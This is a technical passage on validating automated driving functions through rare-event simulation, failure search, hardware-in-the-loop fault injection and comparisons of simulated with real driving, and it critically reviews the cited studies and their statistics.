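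The method requires q to be above zero wherever a crash is possible. If an engineer leaves out ordinary cut-ins on the assumption that they never lead to a crash, and some do, the estimated rate will be too low. Including a few ordinary cut-ins meets the requirement but may not help much in practice. If the system also crashes in one ordinary cut-in per million, the true rate is 3 per million, but 5,000 ordinary runs will almost certainly contain no such crash, and the estimate will stay near 2 per million. If they do contain one, its weight of about 2 raises the estimate to about 200 per million.

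Calculating the weights also requires knowing P. If P puts abrupt cut-ins at 1 in 10,000 but the true figure is 1 in 1,000, the real crash rate is ten times the estimate. More runs will make the estimate more precise but won't correct this error. Nor will they correct an error in the tyre or sensor model, which is present in every run.

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) applies importance sampling to whole drives in traffic. The simulated vehicles normally drive as people do in recorded traffic, but at selected moments one of them may make a dangerous move, such as a cut-in, with a probability that a neural network has learned. The network learned by trial and error, which is difficult when crashes are so rare. In a first experiment, it learned to cause crashes when the researchers discarded the 99.3 per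 cent of time steps in which no crash was near, but learned nothing useful when they kept all the data.

The table shows how many tests it took to estimate the crash rate to within about 30 per cent:

| Test | Natural traffic | Trained traffic |
|---|---|---|
| 400 metres, two-lane motorway | 190 million | 91,000 |
| 25 kilometres, three-lane motorway | 1.7 million | 1,800 |
| A roundabout in Germany | 8.9 million | 3,760 |
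| Real car, motorway test track | 25 million | 156 |
| Real car, urban test track | 21 million | 117 |

The last two rows report vehicle-in-the-loop tests, in which a real Lincoln running Autoware drove on an empty track among virtual vehicles. The 25 million figure is the calculated distance that testing in natural traffic would have required.

To check that the correction worked, the researchers also simulated 234 million drives in natural traffic. About 1 in 6.3 million ended in a crash, compared with about 1 in 310 with the trained traffic. After weighting, the crash rates agreed, as did the crash types and severity. The check on types is coarse because 234 million drives at that rate produce only about 37 crashes.

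In a side result from Feng and colleagues, a network trained in a different way caused more and more crashes, as intended, but the weighted estimate came out too low. They noticed the error because they had the natural traffic for comparison. A company that uses the method to avoid those 234 million runs won't have that comparison, so it might miss such an error.

Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased, meaning that on average they match the estimates from the simulated natural traffic. This does not show that the simulated traffic matches real traffic. They mainly varied road layouts and the behaviour of other vehicles, and left other factors, such as weather, to later work. For the motorway system, the method could give a good estimate of crashes caused by late or clumsy reactions to cut-ins. The estimate would not include crashes caused by the radar software mistaking the steel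 gantry for a stopped vehicle.

Engineers can also use simulated dangerous situations to improve the driving software. University of Michigan Engineering (2026) reports that training with data that made better use of near misses, alongside crashes, improved safety performance by 90 per cent. A team that does this should keep the training and test scenarios separate. Otherwise the software may pass a test because it was trained on the same scenarios.

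### Searching for failures

Early in a project, finding out what makes the system fail matters more than knowing its crash rate. A team can look for failures with search methods that choose each new run based on earlier results. These methods don't need assumptions about how often a situation occurs, so they don't produce a crash rate.

*Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function* (Awasthi, Imran and colleagues, 2025) tests one such method, Bayesian optimisation, on a program that plans a car's path past a slower vehicle on a straight two-lane motorway. The method begins with a few runs spread across the parameter ranges, in this study five per parameter. It uses the results to build a statistical model that predicts how badly each untested combination would go and how uncertain that prediction is. A selection rule picks the next run,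 the simulator carries it out, and the result updates the model.

The selection rule has to balance following up known bad results with exploring unknown regions. One rule, probability of improvement, picks the run most likely to be worse than the worst so far. Suppose the car has strayed at most 3.0 metres from the centre line, and 3.5 metres counts as leaving the road. For run A the model predicts 3.1 metres, give or take 0.1. For run B it predicts 2.5, give or take 1.0. The rule picks A, which has an 84 per cent chance of exceeding 3.0 metres, compared with 31 per cent for B. But A has practically no chance of passing 3.5 metres, while B has a 16 per cent chance. The alternative rule in the study, Thompson sampling, uses the model to draw one random guess at how far the car would stray in every possible run, then tests the run with the largest guessed deviation. This gives runs in uncertain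 regions, such as B, a better chance of being tested.

For comparison, the researchers first ran complete grids. The grid for three parameters (both speeds and the initial gap) had 1,331 runs. Adding the car's position in its lane, wind and road friction increased this to 19,800, and they had to limit one parameter to three values to keep the grid that small. In failed runs, either the car left the road or the planner found no solution at the start.

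In the three-parameter case, they repeated each search ten times with a limit of 150 runs. Thompson sampling found both kinds of failure every time, typically in fewer than 100 runs. Searches using probability of improvement missed one kind five times out of ten with one measure of failure, and twice out of ten with another. In the six-parameter case, one search needed 472 runs to find the second kind. Alternating between the two measures made the search more reliable.

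Awasthi and colleagues conclude that the method is one to two orders of magnitude more efficient than running the full grid. That is true, but the full grid is a weak baseline, and the study does not compare the method with picking runs at random. In the smaller grid, 56 runs left the road and 52 had no solution, so random picking would be expected to find a run that left the road after about 24 tries and one with no solution after about 26. In the larger grid, nearly a third of all runs left the road. Because failures were so common, the study is a poor test of how well the method finds rare ones.

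The searches also stopped once they had found both kinds of failure, which the researchers already knew about from the grid. A team on a real project does not have this knowledge, so if it stops after 150 runs with one kind of failure, it cannot tell whether a second exists. It should at least repeat the search with different starting points and measures.

A search can only cover scenarios that its parameters can describe. The six parameters in this study can produce an icy road in a gale, but not a lorry lying on its side. Somebody has to think of that case first, and an engineer can then add it to the scenario file in an afternoon.

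## Hardware-in-the-loop tests and fault injection

A search on ordinary computers can find cut-ins that the driving software handles badly, but it doesn't test the brake control unit. A hardware-in-the-loop (HIL) rig includes the real unit.

### The parts of a rig

The control unit sits on a bench, connected to the test rig through its normal plug. To command brake pressure, it sends a current to a valve or a substitute electrical load. The rig measures this current, and a real-time computer calculates the brake pressure, the car's deceleration and the new gap to the vehicle ahead. The computer converts these values into sensor signals and sends them back to the unit, typically a thousand times a second.

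The brake unit also expects messages from control units that are not on the bench, such as those for the engine and the steering. The rig generates these messages in a simulated vehicle network, with correct counters and checksums, because otherwise the unit would report a fault and switch off some of its functions. Relays between the rig and the plug create electrical faults by disconnecting a wire or connecting it to ground, the battery or a neighbouring wire. An adjustable power supply can imitate a weak battery. An ordinary PC loads the models, starts the tests and records the results.

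*A Virtual Testing Framework for Real-Time Validation of Automotive Software Systems* (Abboush, Knieke and Rausch, 2024) describes a research rig of this type at the Technical University of Clausthal. A dSPACE simulator simulates the engine, vehicle, road and traffic, and exchanges messages with the controller at 500 kilobits per second over a CAN bus, a common type of vehicle network. The controller is a prototyping computer with a 900 MHz processor, used in place of a production control unit. The rig is good enough for studying how a fault spreads through a car's functions, but its timing and memory results would not apply to a production unit, which has a different processor. The supplier in the earlier example therefore has to put its own hardware sample on the bench.

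### Supplying the sensor data

Engineers have four common ways to present the simulated road to the control unit. Each leaves a different part of the sensing chain untested:

| Method | What the rig supplies | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Object list | A finished list, such as "lorry, 80 metres, stationary" | The whole sensor and the software that recognises objects |
| Raw data injection | Simulated pixels or radar samples, fed in behind the sensor's front end | The lens and image chip, or the radar antenna |
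| Screen in front of the camera | A film of the simulated road | The response to real glare, depth and a dirty windscreen |
| Radar echo generator | Radio echoes that the real radar receives | The many overlapping reflections from real objects |

An echo generator picks up the radar's signal and returns it after a delay of 2d/c, where d is the simulated distance and c the speed of light. For a lorry 80 metres away, the delay is 0.53 microseconds. The generator also shifts the signal's frequency by 2vf/c to imitate a closing speed v, where f is the radar's transmission frequency. For a 77 gigahertz radar approaching a stationary lorry at 130 km/h, the shift is about 18.5 kilohertz.

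*Functional Testing of ADAS/AD along the Vehicle Life Cycle* (Agostinelli, Schäfers and colleagues, 2024) describes dSPACE's equipment for the last two methods. The camera faces a high-resolution monitor in a closed, dark box. The radar stands in a round chamber of five rotating rings, which carry the antennas and set the direction of each echo. In a demonstration, a slower car cut in ahead of the test car and later swerved around a lorry, and the distances the radar measured matched the simulated ones well.

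Before this comparison, the dSPACE engineers corrected the radar data for the sensor's delay. That is fair for checking whether the distances are right, but it means the comparison did not test whether they arrive in time. The demonstration was also an easy test of the camera, because its recognition program distinguished only vehicles and road signs.

For the motorway system, an object list is enough to test how the brake unit handles a false request, but it cannot show whether the radar mistakes a steel gantry for a stopped vehicle. An echo generator uses the real radar, but a gantry with crash barriers beside it returns far more reflections than a few antennas can imitate. Recordings from real roads or a drive under a real gantry are probably better evidence of whether the radar makes this mistake.

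### The real-time constraint

In a software-in-the-loop (SIL) test, the simulator can take five milliseconds to calculate one millisecond of driving without changing the result. On a hardware-in-the-loop (HIL) rig, the control unit's clock keeps running, so the real-time computer has to finish every step on time. In the rig that Abboush, Knieke and Rausch describe, the longest calculation took 0.738 milliseconds of a 1-millisecond step. Adding a tyre model that needed another 0.3 milliseconds would make the computer miss its deadline. HIL tests therefore often need simpler models of the car and road than SIL tests.

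The rig also adds delay. Drawing a camera image takes time, and a monitor that refreshes 60 times a second can add up to 17 milliseconds more. If the delays total 50 milliseconds, a car at 130 km/h (36.1 metres per second) travels 1.8 metres before the image reaches the camera. The system then brakes 1.8 metres later than it would on the road, and may fail a test that it should narrowly pass.

Engineers can compensate for a known, constant delay by drawing every object where it will be 50 milliseconds later. This works well for a stationary lorry but less well for a car that suddenly changes lanes, because nobody can predict the start of the manoeuvre from the car's previous motion.

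An object list causes the opposite error because it arrives without the delay of a real sensor. Solmaz's *Implementing a Hybrid Vehicle-in-the-Loop Testing Methodology for Automated Driving Functions* describes a case from the Austrian research company Virtual Vehicle, in which the control signals began to oscillate when the team replaced simulated data with data from a real camera. The camera's lane data was delayed by about 300 milliseconds, in which time a car at 130 km/h travels 10.8 metres. This error is more dangerous than the monitor's delay because it makes the system perform better in the test than it would with a real sensor.

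### Defects that need the real control unit

Tests on a PC can miss timing and memory defects. The braking routine may need 6 milliseconds when it runs alone, but on the control unit a higher-priority self-test may delay it by another 30 milliseconds. A program that fails to release one kilobyte of memory a minute would use up two megabytes in about 34 hours, which might make a control unit fail but would hardly affect a PC. Running a hardware-in-the-loop rig over a weekend can expose this defect.

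Bus load is easy to estimate. A CAN message with eight bytes of data takes up to 135 bits, or 0.27 milliseconds at 500 kilobits per second. If the control units send 30 such messages every 10 milliseconds, they occupy the bus for 81 per cent of the time. With 40 messages they need 108 per cent, and low-priority messages arrive late or never. Engineers can use the rig to see how the brake unit reacts to this overload, but they need recorded traffic or the other real control units to find out whether it will occur in the car.

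Other defects appear only during start-up. For example, the camera may begin sending messages two seconds after the brake unit is ready. If the brake program interprets the missing messages as a clear road, it will reject a justified braking request from the radar during that time. Engineers also test diagnostics by opening a relay in the wire to the pressure sensor and reading the unit's fault memory. If the unit records "low brake fluid" instead of "broken wire", the workshop will check the wrong part. A virtual ECU with the production basic software can reveal some of these start-up and diagnostic errors earlier, but only those that do not depend on real voltages and timing.

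### Fault types and where to insert them

Most tests of a braking function start with working components. Fault injection, which ISO 26262 recommends at several levels, checks whether the safety mechanisms work when a component fails. *Automating Fault Test Cases Generation and Execution for Automotive Safety Validation* (Amyan, Abboush et al., 2024) describes it as mainly a test of robustness against random faults, and less a test of whether the function does its normal job.

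Abboush, Bamal and colleagues (2022) use nine types of signal fault in *Hardware-in-the-Loop-Based Real-Time Fault Injection Framework for Dynamic Behavior Analysis*. In the table, h(t) is the correct signal, here the radar's reading of the distance to a vehicle ahead. The true distance starts at 60 metres and shrinks by 8 metres per second. The numbers are illustrative.

| Fault | Faulty signal | What the control unit receives |
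|---|---|---|
| Gain | g · h(t) | 90 metres, if g is 1.5 |
| Offset | h(t) + b | 70 metres, if b is 10 |
| Stuck-at | b | 60 metres, even as the gap closes |
| Hard-over | The sensor's extreme value | 250 metres |
| Delay | h(t − τ) | 62.4 metres, if τ is 0.3 seconds |
| Noise | h(t) + n(t) | Values that jump between 55 and 65 metres |
| Drift | h(t) + d(t) | An error that grows by a metre a minute |
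| Spike | h(t) + s(t) | 5 metres, in a single message |
| Packet loss | h(t) or nothing | Some messages fail to arrive |

Engineers can insert faults in the wiring with electrical switches, in bus messages with software on the rig, and in the processor with special tools that flip single bits. Abboush, Bamal and colleagues change the messages between the simulator and the controller, without changing the programs on either side. Earlier methods often added fault blocks to the model, but on a rig these blocks take up computing time and can alter the timing under test.

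The insertion point also determines which safety mechanism has to respond. If engineers change the distance in a message but leave the old checksum, the brake unit should reject the message as corrupted. If they calculate a new checksum, the message looks valid, and only a comparison with another sensor can expose the false distance. An instruction to "corrupt the radar distance" is therefore incomplete unless it also specifies whether to recalculate the checksum.

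The number of possible tests grows quickly. Nine fault types on 12 sensor signals at 100 moments in a drive make 10,800 tests. Abboush, Knieke and Rausch measured about 40 seconds for each test case on their rig, so running them all would take five days. Testing pairs of faults in two different signals would take about 249 days. Under ISO 26262, engineers can generally disregard combinations of three or more independent faults unless the safety concept shows them to be relevant, but they still have to choose which pairs to test.

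### The fault tolerant time interval

ISO 26262 defines the fault tolerant time interval (FTTI) as the shortest time from the occurrence of a fault to a possible hazardous event if no safety mechanism intervenes. The total time to detect the fault and react to it must be shorter than this interval.

The fault-tolerant time interval (FTTI) depends on how the car behaves in traffic, so engineers cannot determine it on the rig. Suppose track tests show that following drivers can cope with up to 400 milliseconds of false full braking. The FTTI is then 400 milliseconds, during which braking at 8 m/s² slows the car by at most 3.2 m/s (11.5 km/h). The brake unit is required to cancel a false request within 300 milliseconds, which leaves at most 100 milliseconds for the message to arrive and the brake pressure to fall.

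The supplier still has to run TC-311b, the postponed low-voltage test, with the same false radar request as before. This time, the rig also lowers the supply voltage briefly to 9 volts, the lowest level that the unit's safety manual allows. The supplier repeats the test 200 times and places the voltage drop at a different moment in each run. In 194 runs the unit behaves as before. In six, its processor restarts. The following table gives invented but plausible times, in milliseconds after the radar fault:

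| Event | Without restart | With restart |
|---|---|---|
| False request reaches the brake unit | 20 | 20 |
| Processor restarts | – | 80 |
| Program runs again | – | 260 |
| Comparison routine rejects the request | 110 | 350 |
| Unit withdraws its pressure command | 270 | 510 |
| Brake pressure has fallen | 350 | 590 |
| **Result against the FTTI of 400** | **Passed** | **Failed** |

During the restart, the valve holds the last pressure, so the car keeps braking. A SIL test would miss this unless somebody had thought to program the restart. A single HIL run would probably miss it too, since only 3 per cent of the voltage drops cause a restart.

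The supplier could add a circuit that releases the pressure whenever the processor stops. That would satisfy the goal against unwanted braking but violate the other one, because a restart during a real emergency stop would leave the car without braking for at least 180 milliseconds, or 6.5 metres at 130 km/h. A capacitor that keeps the processor running through the voltage drop is the better repair. The supplier then has to repeat the test with the new hardware.

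For these measurements, the rig must record the fault and the brake pressure on the same clock. If the pressure reading reaches the log 50 milliseconds late, the ordinary run appears to take exactly 400 milliseconds and no longer passes.

### What fault experiments have found

In the 2022 experiments, Abboush and colleagues injected their nine faults into a simulated petrol-engine car and compared each drive with a fault-free "golden run". The effects differed widely. When they added 1,800 to the engine speed sensor's reading, the engine stopped within a second. Noise on the accelerator pedal signal raised the idle speed from 700–800 to 2,200–2,500 revolutions per minute but hardly changed the speed of the car. When the engine speed signal stuck at zero, nothing happened until the gearbox was in neutral, when the idle speed rose to 2,400. A test that ended a few seconds after the fault would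 not have shown this rise.

The result of a test depends as much on the driving situation as on the fault. In the 2024 experiments, Abboush, Knieke and Rausch added the same noise to the steering angle sensor in two drives. The controller handled the noise on a simple route past roadworks. In a town with many changes of speed and direction, the car could no longer follow its planned drive, a failure that testing only the first route would have missed.

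Engineers therefore have to choose the type, place and time of a fault carefully, and researchers have begun to use language models for part of this work. In *LLMs-Powered Real-Time Fault Injection*, Abboush, Hatahet and Rausch (2025) gave several models 134 written safety requirements. The models had to sort the requirements into those about sensors and those about actuators, then name the sensor in which to inject a fault. GPT-4o did best. On a measure that combines missed and false answers, it scored 88 per cent for sorting the requirements and 97.5 per cent for naming the sensor.

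The second task was fairly easy, because the models chose from a list of five sensors and the requirement often nearly named the right one. The method saves clerical work, and today's stronger models would probably make fewer mistakes, but a test engineer still has to choose the time of the fault, which is a difficult part of the problem. The timing mattered in the researchers' own trial on the rig, where a delay in the accelerator pedal signal did no harm in the first 120 seconds but caused unacceptable engine speeds between 175 and 375 seconds.

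These experiments concern engines and vehicle dynamics. For automated driving, Yuan and Kurdahi (2026), in *FaultGene*, used a rig on which an NVIDIA Jetson, a small computer for embedded AI, ran the driving software. A workstation simulated the road in CARLA and sent camera images ten times a second. In the reference tests, which engineers had prepared by hand, the rig withheld a share of the images. The table shows how often the car completed its task:

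| Images lost | 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following a vehicle | 99.6% | 99.6% | 97.9% | 94.2% |
| Driving through a sharp bend | 100% | 99.6% | 96.3% | 88.8% |
| Overtaking | 97.1% | 87.5% | 73.8% | 54.6% |

When 10 per cent of images are lost, the software misses one image a second on average, and losing a single image leaves a gap of 200 milliseconds between images. This loss rate hardly affects following but makes overtaking fail almost half the time. An average over all three tasks would hide this difference, so a requirement such as "the system shall tolerate 5 per cent lost images" should specify the manoeuvre.

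The researchers also flipped bits in the processor's calculations. Faults in the control software did the most damage, followed by faults in planning and then perception. This is plausible because a wrong steering or braking command goes straight to the actuators, whereas the system may correct a perception error with the next image. The result supports the decision to check the motorway system's braking requests in the brake unit, at the end of the chain.

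Yuan and Kurdahi mainly wanted to have a language model write such tests. Special training raised the share of the model's test programs that ran to completion from 55 to 89 per cent. The generated tests ranked the three manoeuvres in the same order as the hand-made tests, but at a 10 per cent loss the car completed 62.3 per cent of the overtaking runs in the generated tests and 54.6 per cent in the hand-made ones. The generated tests are therefore useful for finding weak points, but a safety case should not rely on their exact percentages. Yuan and Kurdahi did not run the same faults in a SIL test, so their results do not show how much the real hardware added.

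Fault injection produces large amounts of data, and someone has to find the cause of each failed test. In *Representative Dataset Generation Framework for AI-based Failure Analysis during real-time Validation*, Abboush, Knieke and Rausch (2026) recorded nine single faults and 15 combinations on a HIL rig to train programs for this task. Such recordings are valuable because carmakers rarely publish theirs and failures in real cars seldom come with labels. A program trained on them can recognise the kinds of faults that were injected, but an engineer would still have to examine the cases it cannot classify.

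### Vehicle-in-the-loop tests

A rig with one control unit has no real tyres and usually no real brakes. A vehicle-in-the-loop (VIL) test adds both, while the dangerous traffic remains virtual.

Solmaz's team tested driving software in a Ford Mondeo on an empty track near Graz. Satellite positioning and other sensors sent the car's position, speed and direction to a computer in the boot, which placed the car in simulated traffic. The computer sent object lists and lane data to the driving software, which then steered, accelerated and braked the real car. The test therefore included the car's real mass, brake response and hardware delays, all of which are hard to model. However, the object lists bypassed the car's camera and radar.

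Agostinelli and colleagues describe a test in which the car stands on rollers that allow it to accelerate, brake and steer, with a monitor and radar antennas in front of it. The test needs no access to the car's network or control units, so an inspection centre can use it on a customer's car. It uses the car's real sensors, but the car stays in place, so its body does not dip when it brakes and its acceleration sensors register no deceleration. The rollers also do not reproduce the grip of a wet road.

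For the motorway system's emergency stop, the track version of vehicle-in-the-loop (VIL) testing is better for measuring the braking distance, while the roller version is better for checking the chain from camera to brake command. Neither fully replaces a track test with a physical dummy, which involves the sensors and the car's motion together. VIL is most useful for situations too dangerous to test with a dummy or too complicated to repeat, such as a cut-in at 130 km/h with another car close behind.

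### Choosing a sufficiently valid test bench

Engineers usually choose between these arrangements by experience. Steimle, Weber and Maurer (2021) propose a systematic method in *Toward Generating Sufficiently Valid Test Case Results*. They describe each bench by ten features, including the road, other moving objects, sensors, vehicle dynamics and the driver, each of which can be real, simulated or emulated. An emulated element, such as a balloon car or a development version of the radar, is physical but differs from the final one.

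Their example is a motorway system at 120 km/h. A car overtakes it at 130 km/h and pulls in when it is 20 metres ahead. The available benches are a SIL simulator, a HIL rig with a simple and a more detailed model of the car's motion, and a test vehicle. The method has eight steps:

1. **Exclude benches that cannot operate the test object.** The test concerns the real control unit, so SIL drops out.
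2. **Check every element for validity.** The engineers expect gentle braking and almost no sideways acceleration. The simple model is valid up to 3 m/s² sideways, so it qualifies.
3. **Combine the valid elements** and check that connecting them causes no new errors. This leaves two versions of the rig and the test vehicle.
4. **Estimate the cost.** On the example's scale, the rig costs 3 with the simple model and 4 with the detailed one. The vehicle costs 8.
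5. **Choose the cheapest valid arrangement**, the rig with the simple model.
6. **Run the test.**
7. **Check whether every element stayed within its valid range.** The system unexpectedly changed lanes and reached 3.5 m/s² sideways, so the result does not count.
8. **Correct the requirement and repeat from step 2.** This time the method selects the detailed model, which is valid up to 8 m/s².

An earlier method by Schuldt treated model quality as one factor in the cost. Steimle and colleagues rightly object that validity must be a precondition, because a low cost cannot make up for a wrong result. The seventh step is also valuable by itself, because engineers can add an automatic check of the recorded accelerations to any rig, which would catch runs that passed only because the simulated car had more grip than the real one.

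The method has a serious practical gap. It requires each model's valid range, but for many models, especially of sensors, there is no accepted way to determine it, so experts have to estimate. Steimle and colleagues acknowledge that, strictly speaking, an automated version would currently have to reject every model without an objectively determined range. It would then assign most tests to the real vehicle, which the method is meant to avoid. Until better measures exist, a team can at least record the expert's estimate and the reason for it, so that an assessor can challenge both.

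### Moving tests from the rig to software

Dickert, Schulz-Andres and Meier (2026), in *Hardware-in-the-Loop-Tests in die Cloud verlagern*, write that many teams developing software for embedded devices find HIL rigs too expensive, hard to scale and laborious to maintain. Elektroniknet's *Warum die Bedeutung von Software-in-the-Loop wächst*, published in July 2026, argues that testing at the end of development can no longer keep pace with software development. It recommends finding more defects in SIL tests and keeping the scarce HIL rigs for final confirmation.

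Yuan and Kurdahi allow 12 minutes for each HIL run, including preparation, while Abboush, Knieke and Rausch measured 40 seconds. At these rates, the OEM's 40,000 combinations of sensor faults would occupy one rig for between 19 days and 11 months. A thousand ordinary computers could finish them in a morning. It also makes little sense to use a rig to find simple coding errors, such as "or" typed instead of "and".

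As another solution, Dickert and colleagues consider moving HIL tests into the cloud so that teams could share real control units in a central laboratory. For a braking test, the control unit and the real-time computer would still have to stand next to each other. If the signals between them took 30 milliseconds to cross the internet, the car would travel 1.1 metres in that time.

The pass criterion determines how much a company loses by moving a test to SIL. Little is lost if the test checks whether the system issues a brake command for a cut-in, but a test with a limit in milliseconds, volts or bytes loses its main purpose. SIL would have missed the restart at 9 volts, for example. The company should keep tests with such limits on the rig and also repeat a random sample of the others there, including some that passed in SIL.

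Using the rig for final confirmation, as Elektroniknet suggests, is sensible for most tests but risky for hardware effects. If the supplier discovers the restart a month before production, it has to change a circuit board it has already ordered in large numbers. A small set of HIL tests should therefore start with the first hardware sample and run throughout development. Engineers can feed the results back into the simulation, as Solmaz's team did. After the team found the camera's 300-millisecond delay and added it to its model, the simulation produced similar oscillations, and the engineers could correct the control software at their desks.

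## Experiments that compare simulation with real driving

Solmaz's team found the camera's 300-millisecond delay only because it compared its simulation with a real camera. Researchers have published many comparisons of simulated and real driving, but few have checked whether a function that passes a test in the simulator also passes it on the road.

Lambertenghi and colleagues call the difference between a simulated run and its real counterpart the reality gap. Of the 235 studies in their October 2026 survey, 76 per cent try to reduce the gap, for example with a better sensor model. The others only measure it. Most of the measurements belong to four families:

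| What the researchers compared | Studies |
|---|---|
| Sensor data or the detection of objects | 107 |
| Driving behaviour, such as speed and path | 96 |
| Vehicle dynamics, such as acceleration and steering | 37 |
| Safety outcomes, such as collisions | 34 |

Only 61 studies use metrics from more than one family, and three use all four. Only eight report a pass/fail rate or how often automated driving had to be stopped. Most of this research therefore shows how closely two images or two paths resemble each other. Such comparisons are useful for improving a simulator, but they do not show how far a test engineer can trust a pass.

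A simulator can mislead that engineer in two ways. **False confidence** arises when the system passes in simulation but fails in reality. A **false alarm** is a failure in simulation that does not occur in reality. A false alarm may cost a week's work on a fault that exists only in the simulator's tyre model, while false confidence can put a dangerous car on the road. Two rates express these errors:

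false-confidence rate = simulated passes that fail in reality / all simulated passes

false-alarm rate = simulated failures that pass in reality / all simulated failures

### One pedestrian scenario on the track and in simulation

*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment that is still one of the most useful because it reports whether runs were safe or unsafe. At GoMentum Station, a test site in California, the researchers tested a Lincoln fitted with a lidar (a laser scanner) and running the Apollo driving software. They also built a detailed virtual copy of the site's streets. In the scenario, the car turns right while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates and walks on. A run was unsafe if the centre of the car, 2.1 metres behind the front bumper, came within 2.5 metres of the pedestrian.

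The team varied when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before hesitating and how long they hesitated. About 2 per cent of 1,294 simulated runs were unsafe. For the track, the team chose two unsafe test cases, three that were safe but close to unsafe ones, and two that were comfortably safe. It drove the seven cases 23 times in total, with a dummy as the pedestrian:

| | Unsafe on the track | Safe on the track | Total |
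|---|---|---|---|
| **Unsafe in simulation** | 5 | 3 (false alarms) | 8 |
| **Safe in simulation** | 1 (false confidence) | 14 | 15 |

The false-alarm rate is 3/8 (37.5 per cent) and the false-confidence rate is 1/15 (6.7 per cent). Neither figure is precise, because there were so few runs. Even if the runs were independent, the 95 per cent confidence intervals would be 9 to 76 per cent for false alarms and 0.2 to 32 per cent for false confidence. The runs repeat the same seven cases, so they are not independent and the real uncertainty is greater.

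It is also doubtful that the simulator caused these errors. On the track, one of the two unsafe test cases led to two safe and two unsafe runs, and the other led to one safe and three unsafe runs. The simulator produced a single verdict for each of the seven cases, and any other set of seven verdicts would have produced at least four mismatches. Some of the variation may come from the test equipment, because a person started the dummy by hand when a countdown ended. A fairer comparison would repeat each test many times in both environments and compare how often it fails.

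The one case of false confidence shows that a wide margin in simulation may not hold on the track. In simulation, the car stayed 5.85 metres from the pedestrian, further than in one of the comfortably safe cases, but in one track run the distance fell to 1.94 metres.

Even with a low false-confidence rate, most of the real failures can be among the simulated passes, because passes are so numerous. If the two rates held for all 1,294 simulated runs, about 16 real failures would be among the 26 or so simulated failures, and about 85 would be among the passes. The true number among the passes is probably much lower than 85, since ten of the 15 passes driven on the track came from borderline cases. A team that takes only its simulated failures to the track cannot find out how many of its simulated passes would fail there.

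Fremont and colleagues attribute four of the six unsafe runs to planning, mostly to Apollo alternating between yielding and overtaking. In the fifth, the software wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. In the sixth, the car hit the dummy after the software failed to detect it for at least a second. The tests used a January 2019 version of Apollo, so these rates do not describe current systems. In 2026, Lambertenghi and colleagues were still calling for benchmarks that publish the full pass/fail table, which suggests that larger sets of paired verdicts are scarce.

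### Model cars and their virtual copies

Small cars make it cheaper to collect many pairs of real and simulated drives. For *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) drove a 1:16-scale car around an 11-metre indoor track and a virtual copy of the car around a virtual copy of the track. They used three neural networks, one at a time, to keep the car in its lane. During each lap, they disturbed the camera images, using the same kinds and strengths of disturbance in both environments. Some images had ordinary corruptions, such as blur. Others were adversarial, meaning that they contained a faint pattern computed to make the network err.

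Adding up their results for the three networks gives the following numbers of laps without a failure:

| Disturbance | Laps in each environment | Completed in simulation | Completed by the model car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 60 | 15 | 17 |
| Blur | 75 | 21 | 13 |
| Fog, frost, snow and rain effects | 60 | 4 | 7 |
| Brightness, contrast and saturation | 45 | 18 | 7 |
| Reduced resolution and distortion | 45 | 30 | 35 |
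| Adversarial images | 36 | 4 | 14 |

Across all the ordinary corruptions, 197 laps failed in simulation and 206 on the real track. These totals are close because large errors in opposite directions offset each other. With changed brightness, contrast or saturation, 18 laps passed in simulation but only seven in reality, so at least 11 of the 18 simulated passes (at least 61 per cent) gave false confidence. For blur, the same calculation for each network gives at least 10 of 21. The real failures were also more severe, with the model car leaving the track for good in 191 laps, compared with 152 in simulation.

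Adversarial images had the opposite effect. The counts for each network imply that 22 of the 36 pairs failed in both environments, four passed in both, and ten failed only in simulation, so 31 per cent of the failures in simulation were false alarms. Stocco and colleagues suggest that real images vary more and contain more noise, which disturbs the computed pattern.

In undisturbed driving, there was no statistically significant difference between the steering commands of the simulated and real cars, but their positions on the road did differ significantly. The real car followed a less smooth path. Stocco and colleagues suggest noisier images and the delay between the network's output and the mechanical response as possible reasons.

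One weakness of the study is that the team trained one copy of each network on virtual images and another on real ones, so some of the differences may come from training. The car was also limited to about 5 km/h and met no traffic.

The study compared only full simulation with full reality, so it could not show which simulated part caused a difference. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) adds two intermediate steps, using one small vehicle for SIL, VIL, mixed reality (which combines real and virtual surroundings) and fully real driving. If a result changes between two neighbouring steps, the parts the researchers swapped there are the likely cause.

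### High correlations for speed and steering

Comparisons using full-size cars have mostly focused on how the car moves. *Correlation of Software-in-the-Loop Simulation with Physical Testing for Autonomous Driving* (2024) reports how Volvo Cars checked its SIL toolchain. On a test track, the engineers drove towards a stationary target and staged cut-outs, in which the vehicle ahead leaves the lane, and cut-ins. They then adjusted the simulated scenarios to match what had happened on the track.

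This adjustment is fair if the aim is to check the models of the car and its software, because otherwise a target vehicle that started late would look like a simulator error. But it makes the task easier than predicting a test that nobody has driven yet. The toolchain used ideal sensor models, so the comparison covered planning, control and vehicle motion, but not perception.

Two studies from 2025 report very high agreement. Chen, Tang and Wu (2025), in *Confidence Evaluation Method for Autonomous Driving Simulation Testing*, carried out six sets of experiments for each of their scenarios of steering and of speed control. The correlation between the control curves was above 0.95 throughout. Cui, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *VP-AutoTest*, examined a platform that combines real cars on a test site with virtual traffic. They compared its runs with fully real ones and found these correlations:

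| Scenario | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Following another car | 0.993 |
| Unsignalised intersection | 0.990 |
| Left turn across oncoming traffic | 0.989 |
| Lane change | 0.985 |
| Roundabout | 0.985 |

Both studies use the Pearson correlation coefficient. For simulated values xᵢ and real values yᵢ with averages x̄ and ȳ, it is

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²)

A correlation coefficient r of 1 means that the two curves have the same shape, but they can still differ in size. If real brakes always deliver 80 per cent of the simulated deceleration, r is 1 while both cars are braking. Yet a stop from 130 km/h takes 82 metres in the simulation, at 8 m/s², and 102 metres on the road, at 6.4 m/s². A high correlation is even easier to get for positions. If two cars drive down the same road at constant speeds of 100 and 130 km/h, their positions have a correlation of 1.

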